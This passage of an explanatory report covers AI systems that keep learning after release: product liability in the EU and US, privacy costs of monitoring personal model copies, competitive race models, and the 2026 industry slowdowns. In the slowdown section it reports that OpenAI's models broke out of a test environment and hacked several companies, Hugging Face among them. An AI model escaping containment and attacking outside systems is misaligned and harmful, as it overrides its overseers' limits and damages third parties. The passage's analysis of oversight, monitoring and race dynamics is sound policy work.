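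Continuous learning can also give people more time to bring a claim. They normally have ten years from when a product goes on the market. If learning in the fifth year changed the product enough to count as a "substantial modification", the ten years would start again from the date of that change. Learning that the maker foresaw in its first risk assessment may not qualify.

To use that rule, somebody has to know which version caused the harm and when it appeared. Courts can order a maker to disclose its evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. But a maker can't disclose old versions it didn't save. The directive's introduction supports a presumption of defect when a product lacks the logging that other laws require, so a law requiring learning products to keep logs would help people harmed by them. Without such a law, a claimant can still ask the court to presume a defect if one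 is likely and proving it would be excessively difficult.

### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

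Many state courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which judges defects as of the time of sale or distribution. The owner of the flooded house would therefore usually have to argue that the controller's design was already unsafe at that time, for instance because the maker could have set a minimum temperature that the learning process could not override. If the maker later found out about the danger, it might also have had a duty to warn customers. The EU rule is broader, because a maker can be liable for a software defect that arises at any time while it can send updates.

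The difference would matter more for a device that learns separately in each home than for a service like ChatGPT. OpenAI releases each new version of ChatGPT itself, and an American court could treat each release as a new product.

### Monitoring without reading everything

Wilf-Townsend expects learning models to create pressure for continuous monitoring, for rules on how developers let models change, and for more duties on downstream businesses and users. Limiting learning is attractive because it works before anyone gets hurt, but it is useful only if developers can block harmful changes and still allow helpful ones. Agents have become less safe by saving notes that were individually harmless, which suggests that separating the two will be difficult. Duties on users could also discourage small businesses from using the technology, especially if they can't check it.

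Monitoring reduces users' privacy, because an assistant that learns from someone for a year may hold information about their health, debts and marriage. Even an accurate monitor would expose many innocent people. Suppose 100 of a million personal copies have become dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 dangerous copies and 9,999 safe ones. If people then read the records of every flagged copy, more than 99% of the users exposed would have safe copies.

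Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals, such as worrying content and an unusual jump in computation, before anyone looks at the records. If a second, independent signal were equally accurate, 81 dangerous copies and about 100 safe ones would trigger both. The researchers accept that companies may not be able to combine signals legally or cheaply, particularly when customers run models on rented computers and encrypt their work.

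A company could intrude less by testing each user's copy of the model instead of reading the conversations. It could run standard questions with learning switched off, record only the scores, and look further only if they worsened. This would miss faults that the questions didn't cover, and the model's answers might include private information about its user. But it would have found the fault in the insurance tool without anyone reading a client's file.

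Keeping records of each version raises a similar conflict. To work out why a product caused harm, an investigator may need the old weights or notes, which can contain personal information. The company could compromise by keeping encrypted copies for a fixed period and opening them only after an accident or a court order. But if it deleted them after two years, they would be unavailable for most of the ten-year period for claims.

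## Does competition push companies toward learning systems?

Liability can make a learning product expensive to sell, but a company may still build one if it fears that a rival's product will improve faster. The usual argument is that people's use of a product produces data, the company uses the data to improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, give the example of Google Maps, where more drivers mean better traffic predictions, which attract more drivers. The first company to start this loop might get so far ahead that no rival can catch up.

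The loop requires a company to learn from use. The company can do this by collecting data, training a new model and releasing it frozen, or by letting the released product update itself. Competition could push companies hard toward retraining on user data without pushing them toward products that update themselves.

### Why agents might beat tools

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition favours systems that act and learn. A tool AI, such as a route planner, gives information and leaves the action to a person, while an agent AI acts on its own. Some people had proposed building only tools, because a system that can't act seems less dangerous. Gwern expects anyone who builds only tools to lose to competitors who build agents.

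Part of the argument is that people slow automated work down. Suppose a program and an insurance clerk each spend five minutes on a claim. Making the program ten times faster cuts the total from 10 minutes to 5.5, and no improvement to the program can cut it below five. The better the program gets, the more the company gains by removing the clerk. The clerk may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help, and at first they chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake.

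The same arithmetic applies to people who approve updates. If training a new version takes five hours and reviewing it takes another 43 hours, a company can release an update every two days. A rival that skipped the review could release nearly ten times as many.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a spam filter scores messages from 0 to 1 and has to find the score above which its user wants messages junked. Learning from random messages, it needs roughly 1,000 labelled examples to place this cutoff within 0.001. If it can choose which message to ask about, it can halve the remaining range with each question, so ten questions are enough.

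This is a good argument for agents, which AI companies now sell in large numbers, but a weaker one for learning after release. Several of Gwern's examples involve choices that a system makes during training. AlphaGo, for example, became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself. A company can stop the learning after training and still sell the agent. Claude Code and Codex act for their users but run on frozen weights. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there".

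### Keeping the learning in development

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes how a company could benefit from learning without selling a product that changes itself. Learning would happen only during development, and each release could be "a fixed, stable software object". AI might automate much of the development, but the systems people used would provide bounded services, such as translating a document, and would not need the ability to build better versions of themselves.

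Drexler argues that pooled learning has an economic advantage over individual learning. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 corrections to master a job, and each customer supplies ten a day. An agent that learns alone needs 1,000 days. If 1,000 customers' agents send their corrections to the maker, the maker has all 10,000 after one day. The customers also share the cost, so a $1 million training run costs each of them $1,000, and the maker can test the result before anyone uses it. Drexler points to self-driving cars, which improve by pooling a whole fleet's experience, and a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with them.

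Four years after the report, Drexler judged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that its model of AI development fit reality quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated in it. The agents of late 2026 are more general than the bounded services in the report, but their makers have mostly kept training separate from use.

Pooling data across customers works less well for knowledge that only one customer needs. Knowing what one accountant means by "the usual report" doesn't help anybody else's agent. Businesses may also refuse to share their data, and OpenAI excludes business customers' data from training by default. In these cases the system has to learn separately for each customer, and this is where learning in use is most useful. Even then, the system can often keep what it learns in written memory, without any change to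 its weights.

### When usage data gives a lasting lead

Learning from users can improve a product without giving its maker a lasting advantage. According to Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, Hagiu and Wright consider the common belief in an unbeatable data advantage "usually wrong". Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, list the factors that decide the matter, with examples from many industries:

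| Question | Example where data gives a strong lead | Example where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the data improve the product? | TikTok, whose appeal rests on its recommendations | Smart TVs, since buyers care more about the picture |
| When does more data stop helping? | Driver assistance, where rare dangers matter | Thermostats, which soon learn a user's preferences |
| Can rivals copy the improvement? | Call centres, where outsiders can't see what changed | Software features that anyone can see |
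| Can rivals get similar data elsewhere? | TikTok's data on its users' tastes | Spam filters, whose makers can buy data cheaply |
| Does one user's data help other users? | Traffic predictions | Thermostats |

Data can also go out of date. If spammers change their tricks every week, last year's emails do little to help a filter catch new spam, so a leading filter can't rely on its old data to stay ahead. It has to keep learning just to remain useful. Competition can therefore force every company in a market to keep its product learning from use, even when none of them gains a lasting lead.

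A company with less data can also win if it has more left to learn. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the value of firm $i$'s product to a customer is

$$s_i + f_i\big(\min\{N_i, \bar N_i\}\big),$$

where $s_i$ is its value without learning, $N_i$ is the number of periods in which the firm has served the market, $f_i$ is the value that learning adds, and $\bar N_i$ is the point where more data stops helping. Suppose an established product is worth 10 without learning and has gained the full 4 that learning can add. A newcomer's product is worth only 9, but one period of customer data would add 6. Both products cost the same to supply.

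If the established firm sells at cost, the newcomer has to sell at 5 below cost to win its first customers. From the next period on, its product is worth 15 and the established firm's is worth 14, so it can earn 1 per period. If the newcomer values each period's earnings at 90% of the previous period's, this income is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ today, which more than covers the initial loss of 5. At 80%, the income is worth only 4, which doesn't cover the loss, so the established firm keeps the market. A newcomer with a better learning method can therefore overcome a rival's head start if its investors are patient enough.

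Economists and lawyers disagree about how much of this applies to AI. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that developers of generative AI can get training data from open sources or buy it, so lack of data does not currently keep new firms out. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, uses Google's search monopoly to argue that market power comes increasingly from controlling future data and feedback loops, and less from stored data. Both could be right, because a new company can buy a large collection of text but can't easily buy a record of what programmers did after a rival's model suggested an edit.

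Learning about each customer separately appeals to companies for a different reason, which is that it makes customers harder to lose. After a year with one assistant, a user who switches has to teach the new one everything again. How hard it is to switch depends partly on where the system stores what it has learned. People can copy a memory file into a rival's product, but a change to one model's weights is useless in another model. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to prefer learning in the weights, even when a memory file would serve those customers just as well.

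### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms sell similar products, and each must decide whether its product will learn in use. The table shows what one firm earns in a year, in millions of dollars:

| | Rival stays fixed | Rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays fixed | 10 | 5 |
| Firm learns | 14 | 8 |

The firm earns 4 more by using a learning system if its rival keeps fixed software, and 3 more if the rival also uses a learning system. The rival faces the same choice, so both use learning systems, and each earns 8 after paying for accidents. Each would have earned 10 if both had kept fixed software, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

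Now suppose the law adds a liability cost of 5 for any firm whose product learns. Learning then earns 9 against a fixed rival and 3 against a learning one, so staying fixed is better either way. Any cost above 4 would have the same effect. With a cost between 3 and 4, learning would be better only against a fixed rival, and the likely result is that one firm learns and the other doesn't.

Firms care about what they expect to pay, which depends on whether victims can win their cases. If a $100 million accident has a 5% chance of happening each year, full liability costs a firm $5 million a year on average. If victims could prove only half of their cases, the expected cost would fall to $2.5 million a year, and both firms would go back to using learning systems.

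The dilemma also depends on the learner taking customers from its rival. If learning mainly helped each firm keep its existing customers, a fixed firm might still earn 9 when its rival learned. That is more than the 8 it would earn by learning too, so only one firm would learn. Accident costs must also fall within a certain range. If they were so low that two learning firms earned 12 each, both would be better off learning and there would be no dilemma.

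The firms also choose only once in this game. If they meet every year and can see what the other does, each can threaten to learn permanently as soon as its rival does. A firm that breaks the agreement then earns 14 once and 8 a year afterwards, instead of 10 every year. If it values each year's earnings at $\delta$ times the previous year's, keeping the agreement pays when

$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ge 14 + \frac{8\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

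So two patient firms could hold back without any law, although competition authorities might object to an agreement between them.

Finally, the game leaves out Drexler's alternative of pooling data and releasing tested, frozen updates. If such updates attracted most of the extra customers and caused few accidents, a firm would have little reason to let its product learn unsupervised. For products where pooling works, this omission is probably the most unrealistic part of the game.

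### More competitors, and what they know

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which $n$ teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so cutting safety helps a team win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures enmity between the teams.

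Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

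or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the formulas for this case and two others give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more for winning than skimping on safety does. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

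Knowing rivals' capabilities also tends to raise the risk, because a team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to cut back on safety. A later analysis, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that publishing every team's capability is more dangerous than keeping it private only when a small lead is enough to win the race. Otherwise, publication reduces the risk on balance, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

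The race model fits the contest to build the most powerful AI better than it fits decisions about whether products should learn from their users. In most product markets, such as email filters, a slightly better product does not take every customer, and a bad one does not harm everybody.

The risk described in the model also concerns knowledge of capabilities, whereas in the repeated two-firm game each firm needs to know whether its rival is keeping the agreement. Independent inspectors could in principle confirm that a company was following agreed safety rules without revealing how capable its next AI model was.

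### Who is betting on learning from use?

Cursor gives some of the clearest commercial reasons for learning from use. Jackson and colleagues write that use of coding models has grown 10- to 100-fold, and that they want to extract a training signal from it. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code may differ from the norm. Cursor's example supports very fast retraining, but not a product that changes its own weights without a check.

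Oak Lab, a new company, wants to go further and build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Its founders are Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, as they explain in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, so an agent's knowledge can only be approximate and needs constant updating. If this "big world hypothesis" is right, a released system would always have a lot left to learn, even after Drexler's pooled training.

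Oak Lab aims to build a model with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, less than many light bulbs use. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which is optimistic given the method's mixed results so far. Oak Lab is evidence that leading researchers see a commercial future for models that learn by updating their weights, but nobody has yet demonstrated this at the scale they want.

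It is hard to say how much companies invested in continual learning in 2026, because large AI developers can fund this research from their overall model development budgets, and a new memory feature may count as product work.

### Commercial reasons to keep versions fixed

Many business customers prefer a product that stays the same. A bank that has spent months testing a model on its loan documents wants the same model next week. Even an improved model can cause trouble, for example if it writes dates in a format the bank's other software can't read. To accommodate such customers, AI companies let developers select a model version by date and keep using it until the company retires it.

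Personalised weights are also expensive to store and run. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so a million users' copies would take up 140 petabytes. A company could instead give each user an adapter with 0.1% as many weights, which takes up 140 megabytes per person, or 140 terabytes in all. Twenty pages of notes per person take up about 60 kilobytes, or 60 gigabytes in all. Adapters may be affordable for large business customers, but notes are cheaper for ordinary users because they are over 2,000 times smaller and work with a model that everybody shares.

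The EU's new directive adds to these costs because it can make a company liable for what its product learns after the sale. Medical device makers have been cautious even about updates they test first, since few have asked regulators to approve a plan for them.

### The delays and calls to slow down in 2026

Companies have also delayed work on new models for safety reasons, despite competition. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" because of this incident and early evidence that Astra, its next model, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI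 says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in the two-firm game. Some OpenAI researchers had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", and one of them, Leo Gao, argued that survival required a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also thought the company might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

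By September, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though Siddiqui notes that the companies might struggle to agree (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan, so a pause in training might have set it back less than usual. A few days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman expected a shift toward safety to have drawbacks but thought it would be worth it. Several other AI leaders joined the call to slow down that weekend (Huamani and Ortutay, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026).

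Anthropic then announced a delay of its own. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the sequel to a September essay calling for a slowdown. The company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay.

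*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the race model, teams that know they are this close have the strongest reason to cut safety, so Anthropic's decision to pause is some evidence that companies can resist the pressure. It doesn't show that they could resist for long. Six weeks is shorter than the usual gap between competitors, and Anthropic's main rival had already publicly supported slowing down.

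OpenAI still defends competition in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay. It argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent any one group from gaining too much power. It also proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If such standards applied to every company, each could hold back without losing customers to a less careful rival.

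### Learning in use and automated research

The delays of 2026 slowed the development of new models but did not stop released products from learning from their users. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. Amodei's legislative proposals also focus on the development of new models. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include audits, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

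A company that automates its research can build its next model sooner, even if it never trains on customer data, so the pressure to automate research doesn't come from the data loop. At Anthropic, for instance, Claude leads about a quarter of model development, while each released Claude model runs on frozen weights.

Product liability also has less effect on automated research, because AI agents working inside a company usually don't harm outsiders before the company releases something, though the attack on Hugging Face shows that they can. A liability cost that made both firms in the game choose fixed products might therefore do little to slow a race to automate research.

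Automated research could reduce the demand for products that learn in use. If AI cut the time to train and test a new version from three months to a week, customers could have frozen releases that were never more than about a week out of date. A product that updated itself continuously would offer little more, except what it learned about each user. But the people who approve releases would have days instead of months to find out what had changed.
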